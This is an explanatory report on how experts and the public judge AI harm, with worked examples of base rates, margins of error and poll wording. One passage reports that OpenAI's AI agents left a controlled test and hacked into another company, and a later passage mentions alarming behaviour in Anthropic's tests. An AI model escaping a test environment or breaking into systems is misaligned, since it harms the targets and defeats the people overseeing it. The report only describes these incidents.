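# Expert and public views of AI harm, and how that harm can be measured

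## The dispute over AI harm and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for software that does work that used to require a human mind, such as answering questions, driving cars or sorting job applications. Scientists, companies and the public disagree about how much harm it does and how much it might do. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the autumn of 2026, experts disagreed about whether such concern was justified.

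In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day.

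Marcus, though, was reassuring only about extinction, and wrote in the same post that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks. Marcus and Hubinger disagree about one event, the death of everyone within a few years, so a reader learns rather little from either of them about how harmful AI is.

### From the 2023 letters to the alarm of 2026

The public dispute took its present form in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It posed questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilization. Some of these concerns were about things already happening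 in 2023, while others were conjecture about machines that nobody had built.

A footnote to the letter calling for an AI pause cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media so that people can tell it from the real thing, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they called the harms "real and present" and attributed them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems.

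A similar exchange took place in May. After Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, began to warn publicly about its dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that experts had been warning of AI's present risks for years. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center also wrote in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it was crucial to address the damage AI was already doing.

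*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) answered a day later by pointing to the signatories' conduct. It argued that if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the industry leaders among them should shut their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. They were not doing so, which suggested that they did not believe it. This argument works well for people who act on their beliefs, but it looks weaker after 2026, when Hubinger put the odds of that outcome above one in ten and stayed in the job. One explanation is competition, since a company that stops alone may only hand its place to a rival.

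Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial from the same year, also argued that doomsday talk serves technology firms and crowds out other voices. Price and Connelly (2023) objected in *Nature and the Machines* that such an influential journal has to consider the consequences of being wrong, and that *Nature* had not. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, saw no reason why people could not discuss both present and doomsday risks. Nobody in these exchanges denied that AI was already doing harm. They disagreed about whether catastrophe was likely enough and near enough to deserve concern too.

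The public was also uneasy about AI before 2026. A 2023 press release from the Center for AI Safety cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that until September 2026 much of the backlash was about tangible problems: lost jobs, power bills, data centres, and deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures or recordings of real people. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had left a controlled test and hacked into another company. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI firms of "gambling with our lives" in a post that passed 150 million views within days. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI backed the warning, and a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop".

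That Saturday the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, called this a new stance of safety over growth. AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) opens with the question of what the companies had to gain. Coxon could answer that suspicion because he had left two months before his company shares would have vested. The companies were in a different position, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that September, and a warning that a product is enormously powerful also advertises it.

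### Five choices inside one question

Anyone who answers the question "How harmful is AI?" has to settle at least five things first. Two people who settle them differently can argue for a long time even if they agree on all the facts.

In an example with invented numbers, a million people a year ask a chatbot about a medical symptom. Two hundred of them follow a wrong answer and end up in hospital. Another five hundred get a right answer, see a doctor early and avoid a hospital stay.

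One choice is which systems count as AI. *Stochastic Parrots* was about automated systems that companies were already using, while the pause letter was about systems more powerful than GPT-4, which nobody had yet released. VandeHei and Allen found a similar split in 2026 between the office manager who uses AI as a search engine and to improve emails, and the laboratory employee who works with new models weeks before the public sees them, though both say "AI". The same model can also be part of two quite different systems. Noah Smith, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said of the summer's hacks in UW News' *Q&A* (2026) that judging the risk depends on the access, permissions and safeguards the system had. The model in the medical chatbot can do damage only through what people do with its answers when it is limited to a chat window, but it can do damage in other ways if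 it has a password and the tools to run code.

*Harm* is damage that has already occurred, to people, property, institutions or the environment. *Risk* is harm that may occur, and describing it requires both a probability and a severity. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a broken arm is a different risk from a one-in-a-hundred chance of death or an even chance of a broken arm. The chatbot's harm so far is two hundred hospital stays. Its risks might include helping somebody make a poison, which has never happened, though that doesn't rule it out.

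The tense of a poll question also matters. In the same month as Quinnipiac's 73 percent, only 39 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society. The questions also differ in subject, since one is about survival and the other about society in general, so there is no reason to expect the same number from both. "Risk to come" can also mean something other than extinction. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, was more concerned about AI upsetting the economy and social life.

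Harm can be measured gross or net of benefits. The chatbot's gross harm is two hundred hospital stays, but it also prevents five hundred, so its net effect is three hundred fewer stays. Marcus's statement that AI is already causing harm is a gross claim, and it would hold even if AI did far more good than damage. Quinnipiac's pollsters asked for a net judgement on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. A regulator deciding whether to ban the chatbot needs the net figure, but that figure is of no use to a lawyer acting for one of the two hundred people hospitalised.

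The total harm a system causes can also rise while its rate of harm falls. The rate is the harm divided by *exposure*, which is the amount of use the system gets, in miles, users or conversations. For the chatbot, the rate is 200 hospital stays per 1,000,000 users, or one in 5,000. Suppose the company halves this to one in 10,000 while the number of users grows to ten million. The chatbot then puts a thousand people a year in hospital, five times as many as before. The company can truthfully advertise the lower rate while its critics truthfully report the higher total.

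Nick Reese, a former US Homeland Security official, proposed airlines as a model in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He said that people judge an airline by whether it runs on time and how long it has gone without a crash, and that they tolerate failures from AI that they would never accept from a plane. The comparison is useful, but a crash record means little without the number of flights.

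The last of the five is who is harmed. The net figure does not show that the two hundred people in hospital and the five hundred who stayed out of it are different people. Perhaps most of the two hundred had no doctor to check the answer with. People who have never used a chatbot may be harmed too, for example if a data centre raises its neighbours' power bills. Voters seem to draw such distinctions. In a Fox News poll from April 2026, reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026), those who thought AI hurts outnumbered those who thought it helps by 50 points on privacy, but by only 5 on people's daily lives.

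### Base rate, counterfactual and attribution

The example assumed two hundred hospital stays. In practice, someone would have to find them, and counting all the chatbot's users who go into hospital wouldn't be enough. Suppose that 5 percent of people go into hospital in any given year. Out of a million users, 50,000 would then go into hospital even if they had never used the chatbot. The 5 percent is a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs in the relevant population, whether or not AI plays any part. A headline announcing that 50,000 users of a chatbot went into hospital last year would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the chatbot had harmed any of them. The relevant population also has to be chosen carefully, because people who ask about symptoms are probably sicker than average and so have a higher base rate than the country as a whole.

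The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the AI system. Perhaps 150 of the 200 people hospitalized after following the chatbot's bad advice would have found the same advice through a search engine and ended up in hospital anyway. In that case, the chatbot added only 50 hospital stays. The same comparison applies to its benefits. If 480 of the 500 people it seemed to keep out of hospital would have gone to the doctor early anyway, it prevented only 20 stays. The net effect is then 30 more hospital stays, rather than the 300 fewer there seemed to be. The only difference between the two calculations is the assumption about what users would have done without the chatbot, which nobody can observe directly.

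*Attribution* means deciding how much of an outcome the AI system caused. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain that he probably has indigestion. He waits until morning, partly because of the answer, but also because the nearby clinic is closed and he fears the ambulance bill. He might have sought care in time if any one of these had been different, so there is no natural way to divide the blame into percentages. The same problem arises within the AI system. Smith noted that the alarming behaviour in Anthropic's tests depended not only on the model but also heavily on the tools and access people had given it and on how they had set up the experiment.

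### Samples and margins of error

Much of the evidence about who fears which AI harms comes from polls. Pollsters cannot question every adult in a country, so they question a *representative sample*, a smaller group that matches the whole population in traits such as age, sex, region and education. The poll in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) used a sample of 1,277 American adults.

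A different sample of 1,277 people would have given slightly different answers, and the *margin of error* allows for this variation. Reuters gave it as 3 percentage points, so the 39 percent who saw a negative impact represent an estimated 36 to 42 percent of the population. By convention, the margin is wide enough to include the true figure in about 95 samples out of 100. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, it is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin is largest when *p* is one half, and for 1,277 people it is then 2.7 points, close to the figure Reuters gave. Because of the square root, halving the margin requires four times as many people. A larger sample does not correct the bias from a slanted question, and the formula does not account for people who refuse to answer.

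The 2023 pause letter has about 25 times as many signatures as the Reuters/Ipsos poll had respondents, but it does not show what share of AI researchers wanted a pause, because the signatories chose themselves and nobody counted the people who read the letter and declined. Most of the expert opinion that reached the public in September 2026 was self-selected in the same way or came from people whom a journalist had picked. UW News talked to five researchers at one university. Hubinger and a colleague, Samuel Marks, vouched for what other people at AI companies believe, and Marks added that the more senior employees were generally more worried. Marcus rejected Coxon's conclusion but gave this sort of testimony about the right weight when he said that Coxon was in a position to know what might be common thinking at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that presumably not everyone there shared it.

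## How to read a poll of public fear

Pollsters choose who answers, unlike the organisers of an open letter. They also choose the questions, and on AI that choice can change a result by twenty or thirty percentage points, many times the margin of error.

### What Americans said in the autumn of 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the full wording of a question from Quinnipiac University Poll's 30 September release: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Seventy-three percent said they were concerned (38 percent very and 35 percent somewhat), while 25 percent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In the same release, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 percent expected more good than harm.

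The Reuters/Ipsos poll ran online for four days and ended on 20 September. Reuters reported that 39 percent saw AI's impact on society as negative, 11 percent saw it as positive, and the remaining half were unsure or gave no answer. Fifty-five percent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13 percent thought it would be a bad thing. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in early October. In that poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow.

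CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In another question, Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose the humans and 33 percent the agents. Someone who feared both could name only the larger fear, so the 33 percent leaves out people who fear the agents but fear the humans more. CBS asked about the worry itself, so its majority can include them.

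### What a middle answer does

Max Roser, founder of the statistics site Our World in Data, compared five American surveys from 2026 to see how much the wording matters. In all five, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one, but the size of the lead varied. When the Pew Research Center asked in June whether people were more concerned than excited about AI or the reverse, it also offered a middle answer, and 37 percent took it. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society, and almost everybody picked a side (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

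The table lists three of the polls Roser used alongside the Reuters/Ipsos poll and a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania. All dates are in 2026.

| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Everyone else | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% took the middle answer | Roser |
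| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | 1,277 | AI's impact on society | 39% | 11% | 50% unsure or no answer | Reuters |
| Annenberg, 17 February–20 March | 1,330 | Effect on the United States over ten years | 42% | 17% | 41% gave neither answer | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | 11% no opinion | Quinnipiac University Poll |
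| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% | ABC News |

Pessimists outnumber optimists by almost six to one in Pew's figures and by less than one and a half to one in ABC's. A campaigner against AI can truthfully say that only 9 percent of Americans are more excited than concerned, while an industry lobbyist can just as truthfully say that 42 percent think AI is good for society.

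The negative share is only 5 points higher in the ABC row than in the Pew row, but the positive share is 33 points higher. The simplest explanation is that most people who choose a middle answer would give a positive one if there were no middle answer, but this is a guess, because the two questions also differ in subject. To isolate the effect, a pollster would have to ask random halves of the same sample the same question, with a middle answer for one half and without it for the other.

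Some people who choose Pew's middle answer are probably both excited and concerned about AI. In March, Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately. Eighty percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned, and 35 percent were very or somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115 percent, so at least 15 percent must be both. In Pew's format, they fit only in the middle, along with people who feel very little either way.

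Roser's title slightly overstates the case. "No matter how you ask" holds for general questions about AI, but the negative lead can shrink or vanish when the question is narrower. In a March Quinnipiac University Poll, Americans split 45 to 43 on whether AI would do more harm or more good in health care, a gap well within the margin of error, though on education they expected more harm than good by 64 to 27. ABC's respondents were gloomy about AI's effect on society but split 50 to 49 on whether it was good or bad for them personally.

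The wording of a question can even change whether positive or negative views of AI are more common. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4 percent of Americans agreed that AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person, and 34.9 percent agreed that it will make life worse. But 69.5 percent agreed that it would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones.

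Pollsters with a cause can also ask loaded questions. In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults on whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. The question went on to mention biological and nuclear weapons and the blackmail of users. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63 percent said yes and 17 percent said no. The examples put the dangers in people's minds just before they answered. Because of the word "could", the question was only about whether such uses were possible, so a person who thought them extremely unlikely would still have to say yes.

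A "not sure" option may draw more people away from some answers than from others. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll in which 16 percent chose "not sure," 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right and 2 percent said it was too slow. The "too fast" share is nearly the same as in the October poll in Fortune, but the other two answers together are 14 points lower in Pew's poll. People who are content with the pace may hold that view less firmly and choose "not sure" when they can. But the polls were eight months apart, and there was a lot of alarming news in September, so the similar "too fast" shares may be a coincidence.

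### Concern, likelihood, priority and behaviour

People's opinions about AI, their feelings about it and their actions don't translate directly into one another. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) includes this among its main warnings to people who use surveys. Reports of polls often switch between the three within a sentence.

Polls about extinction show most clearly that people can be concerned about an event without thinking it likely. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were concerned about extinction. In a mid-September poll, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But in the October poll from ABC News, only 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. These results, which came within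 about a month of one another, are compatible because concern depends on how bad an event would be as well as how likely it is.

Even Roser, who is careful about wording, restates the 73 percent as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is true only if "risk" includes chances as small as one in a million. None of these polls asked for a probability. One respondent may call a 5 percent chance of extinction high, while another may use the word only for 50 percent or more. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, and these answers don't show whether the public thinks it is more or less likely than that.

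People's forecasts for the country can also differ sharply from their worries about themselves. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 percent of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30 percent of those with jobs were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. Dreksler and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier surveys from North America and Europe. Both answers may be right, because AI could cut jobs overall and still spare most workers. But a politician who sees only the 70 percent figure could overestimate how many workers are worried about their own jobs.

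Priority means how much people care about one thing compared with another. In a March 2026 poll of 1,001 people by Fox News (2026), 66 percent of registered voters were extremely or very concerned about AI. More said the same of inflation (86 percent), health care (81 percent) and gas prices (80 percent), so Americans seem to have many serious concerns at once.

Chapman University in California, which surveys Americans every year about a long list of fears, got a more dramatic ranking from data it collected in the spring. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reported that AI "harming the political process" came third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year. But a ranking doesn't show how far apart the fears are, and it depends on how the list divides the subject. Chapman listed AI's effects on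 politics, the economy, the environment, work and relationships as separate fears, which gave AI several chances to reach the top ten. Percentages are more informative. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2 percent were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, 48.3 percent of air pollution and 69.1 percent of corrupt officials.

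Asking people whether something is important rarely reveals their priorities, because they can say yes to everything. In the October poll that Fortune reported, about eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A question that includes a trade-off, even a hypothetical one, is more informative. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between developing AI safely and keeping a lead over other countries, 73 percent chose safety and 23 percent chose the lead.

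Americans' use of AI has grown along with their worry about it. The share who used AI daily at work rose from 15 to 23 percent between April and November 2025, while the share who never did fell from 58 to 45 percent, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Over roughly the same period, from April 2025 to March 2026, the share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. Some of the new users may have had little choice, if their employers had adopted the tools. In the March poll, 51 percent had used AI to research something they were curious about, but only 21 percent thought they could trust what it told them most or almost all of the time. So rising use is poor evidence that the public is comfortable with AI, and widespread concern doesn't mean that people will stop using it.

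### Is a three-point rise real?

Reuters reported that the share of Americans who saw AI having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since pollsters began asking the question in March. Both figures have sampling error, so the difference between them is less certain than either figure.

Suppose that the August poll also had 1,277 respondents. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the two sample sizes, the margin of error for the change is

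1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

With the numbers from Reuters/Ipsos, this becomes

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) = 1.96 × 0.01915 = 0.0375

or about 3.8 percentage points. The reported rise was 3 points, so sampling noise could account for all of it. If opinion had not moved at all between August and September, two samples of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about one time in eight.

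The real threshold is probably higher, because the formula assumes a simple random sample. Polls usually include too few people from some groups, such as young men, so pollsters count each of those people more heavily. This weighting corrects the balance but adds noise, which statisticians measure with the *design effect*. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. For its summer survey of 1,320 adults, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.67, which raises the margin of error from 2.7 points to about 3.5. If the Reuters/Ipsos polls had the same design effect, a monthly change would have to reach nearly 5 points to stand out from the noise.

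When two polls are about the same size, readers can quickly estimate the margin of error for the difference between them by multiplying the published margin by 1.4. Reuters gave a margin of 3 points, so the margin for the difference is about 4.2 points.

None of this proves that opinion stood still. Samples of this size can easily miss a small change, which would take more polls or a longer period to detect. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 44 to 55 percent in the eleven months to March 2026, which is far too large a change to be chance, given a margin of error of 3.3 points in the later poll and a similar one in the earlier. At the end of September 2026, after weeks of warnings from inside the industry, the figure was 53 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from 55. Americans' view of AI clearly grew more negative between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but there is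 little sign that the September warnings changed what they expected from AI in their own daily lives.

Polls are also harder to compare over long periods because pollsters edit their questions. According to Roser, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered the opposite group by about two to one when Pew first asked in 2021, and by more than five to one in 2026. But in 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", which may sound less threatening than "artificial intelligence". The change in wording could explain some of the shift, but hardly all of it.

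Most people whom pollsters approach never answer. In July, AP-NORC (2026), the polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC, surveyed 1,165 adults. The recruitment rate for its panel was 24.9 percent, and 29.7 percent of the panel members it invited completed the survey, which together give a response rate of 7.4 percent. The stated margin of error of 3.7 points doesn't account for the possibility that the other 93 percent would have answered differently.

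### What 52,000 respondents can and cannot settle

The AI company Anthropic ran a much larger survey, the Anthropic Public Record, through the polling firm YouGov between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports 51,993 respondents aged 16 and over and a national margin of error of 0.6 points. The sample was large enough to give figures for individual states, and job loss was the most common fear in every one, from 57 percent in Mississippi to 71 percent in Iowa.

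Roser would have left Anthropic's survey out of his comparison, because he accepted only surveys that recruited respondents at random, and YouGov uses a panel that people sign up for. He illustrates the danger with an opt-in poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 percent. Anthropic weighted its sample to match the population by state, age, sex, education and ethnicity, but that cannot correct for traits missing from the list. Ease with computers is one such trait, and it matters especially in a survey about AI.

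The most common fears were job loss (64 percent), *cognitive dependency*, in which people who rely on AI can no longer think for themselves (56 percent), and misinformation (52 percent). Anthropic showed people 20 possible harms, asked which ones concerned them personally, and then asked how worried they were on a five-point scale. It counted everyone above the lowest point as worried, so the 64 percent includes people who were only somewhat worried. A stricter cut-off would have produced a smaller number. Even with the low cut-off used, most respondents were not worried about 17 of the 20 harms.

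Anthropic also warns that the survey's percentages for hopes and fears are not comparable, since people could flag as many fears as they liked but pick only three hopes. Job loss got 64 percent, and the most popular hope, curing diseases such as cancer, got 48 percent, but that gap doesn't by itself show that the fear is more common than the hope.

ABC's October poll supports the order of the fears. Of its respondents, who came from a panel that Ipsos recruits at random, 65 percent saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, and 62 percent thought it very possible that people would become unable to decide things for themselves unless AI helped them. More respondents, 73 percent, saw a high risk of hacking.

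In the survey Anthropic sponsored, only 15 percent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, less than for any other institution listed. The federal government got 20 percent and independent experts 43 percent. Bias in favour of Anthropic seems unlikely to have produced that result. In Quinnipiac's September poll, which used a somewhat different question, 24 percent had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies.

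The more people used AI, the less they worried. Among those who used it at work every day, 54 percent feared job loss and 46 percent feared cognitive dependency, compared with 70 and 62 percent of people who didn't use it at all. Chapman's researchers found the same tendency. Marketplace's correspondent, David Brancaccio, said he couldn't tell from the data whether using AI makes people trust it or enthusiasts use it more. Researchers can't separate these explanations by interviewing each person only once. They would need to interview the same people before and after they started using AI.

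Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for public fear of AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. Anthropic found that worry about job loss rises with education and is nearly 10 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those who stopped at high school.

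Anthropic also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. So the people who worried about depending on AI were, by their own account, less dependent on it than the rest. The share of people who fear this harm, 56 percent, is therefore a bad guide to how many have suffered it.

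### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than most other people. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew survey of 25 countries, reports that a median of 34 percent of people were mainly concerned about AI's growing use in daily life and 16 percent were mainly excited. A year later, Pew found that 52 percent of Americans were mainly concerned and 9 percent were mainly excited.

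Answers to other questions look evenly balanced. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness about AI were almost equally common across 32 countries, and that the same people often felt both. In the average country, products and services that use AI made 50 percent of people nervous. In Britain, they made 62 percent nervous and only 29 percent excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Dreksler and colleagues' review found that people in China and India are often more optimistic than Americans or Britons.

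We can therefore conclude that negative views outnumber positive ones in the United States, and probably in Britain, but it would be rash to assume the same of Asia. Pew's global median and Ipsos's global average describe a typical country rather than a typical person, because a country of ten million counts as much as one of a billion.

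## How to read a survey of AI experts

Pollsters can check a sample of American adults against the census, but there is no census of AI experts, so anyone who surveys them must first decide who counts as one. Four recent surveys covered different groups. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, wrote to people who had published at leading AI venues, and half of those who replied put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 5 percent or more. University College London asked a larger group of researchers what worried them most about AI, and about 3 percent named *existential risk*, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A panel of specialists in AI risk gave 18 kinds of risk at least a 10 percent chance, on average, of causing a catastrophe within five years. Severin Field, a fellow of an AI safety programme in Cambridge, asked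 a small mixed group about the beliefs behind such disagreements.

A journalist could introduce any of these results with "experts think". Differences in who answered and what they were asked explain most of the apparent contradictions between the results.

### The AI Impacts survey of published researchers

AI Impacts ran the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) in October 2023, so the answers reflect what researchers thought within a year of ChatGPT's launch. To build the *sampling frame*, the list from which a survey draws its respondents, the team gathered the names of people who had published in 2022 at five major AI conferences or in one journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses and invited everyone. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. With the help of a $50 reward and several reminders,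 they got answers from 2,778 people, or 15 percent.

Nearly every respondent got one of three questions, assigned at random, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
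| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the *mean* is their sum divided by the number of answers. Suppose five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 63 percent. Their median is 5 percent, but their mean is 16.2 percent, mostly because of the 63. The real answers are skewed in the same way, with many small numbers and a minority of very large ones. "The typical researcher says 5 percent" and "researchers say 16 percent on average" are therefore both accurate reports of the table's first row.

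In the last row, the people who got the narrower question gave higher answers, even though extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction through AI by any route. The means differed by 3.2 points, and with groups of this size, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 edition of the survey had the same reversal. Perhaps people find a disaster easier to believe in when the question suggests how it might happen. The difference between 5 and 10 percent shouldn't carry much weight if a few extra words can produce it.

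Wording had a much larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are almost seventy years apart.

An experiment on a different group, described in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), had an even more extreme result. In 2023, the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5 percent when they answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. AI researchers can also be swayed by how a question is asked, as the last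 row of Grace and colleagues' table shows. Grace and colleagues cite a closely related finding about college graduates and suggest that researchers might be less easily swayed because they are more used to numbers, which is plausible.

Almost all respondents were also asked to divide 100 points of probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, assuming that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. For "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", the median was again 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. Across all four questions, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance to such an outcome ranged from 38 to 51 percent, so the claim that "half of AI researchers" did so uses the top of the range.

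### Did the survey attract worried people?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published soon after the results came out, reported that some researchers thought the survey was biased towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected in particular to being told to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, which some researchers don't expect.

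This is a fair criticism of the 100-point question. Someone who thinks such machines have a 50 percent chance of ever existing, and a 5 percent chance of causing disaster if they do, puts the overall risk at 2.5 percent. But the three questions in the table don't assume the machines will exist, and their medians are no lower. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone. The one question that hinted at a mechanism drew the highest answers, so vagueness probably didn't inflate the others.

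Critics also pointed to the funding AI Impacts has received from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and regards AI as a major threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that funding for this work is easy to find, so the group has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money went to the $50 rewards for respondents, which were meant to get answers from people who would otherwise not bother.

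A more serious problem is that the 15 percent who answered may not resemble the 85 percent who didn't. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, ignored her invitation and suspected that people "keen to have their voices heard" were more likely to reply. She also complained that the survey's sample left out the main AI ethics conferences, whose researchers might well have given different answers.

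Grace has good evidence that worried people didn't produce the 5 percent median. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so very few can have quit when they saw the questions about extinction. The median was also 5 percent among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and 9 percent among those who had thought about them a lot. An excess of worried people could therefore have raised the average, but the median would still have been 5 percent without them.

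Sceptics who stayed away, as Dietterich did, are harder to account for. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that about a tenth of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, though she doubts that it was so many. Suppose it was a tenth, that all of them would have put extremely bad outcomes below 5 percent, and that the other non-respondents think like the respondents. In the 100-point question, 57.8 percent of respondents gave such outcomes at least 5 percent. With the missing sceptics included, the share falls to 53 percent:

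0.578 × (18,459 − 1,568) / 18,459 = 0.53

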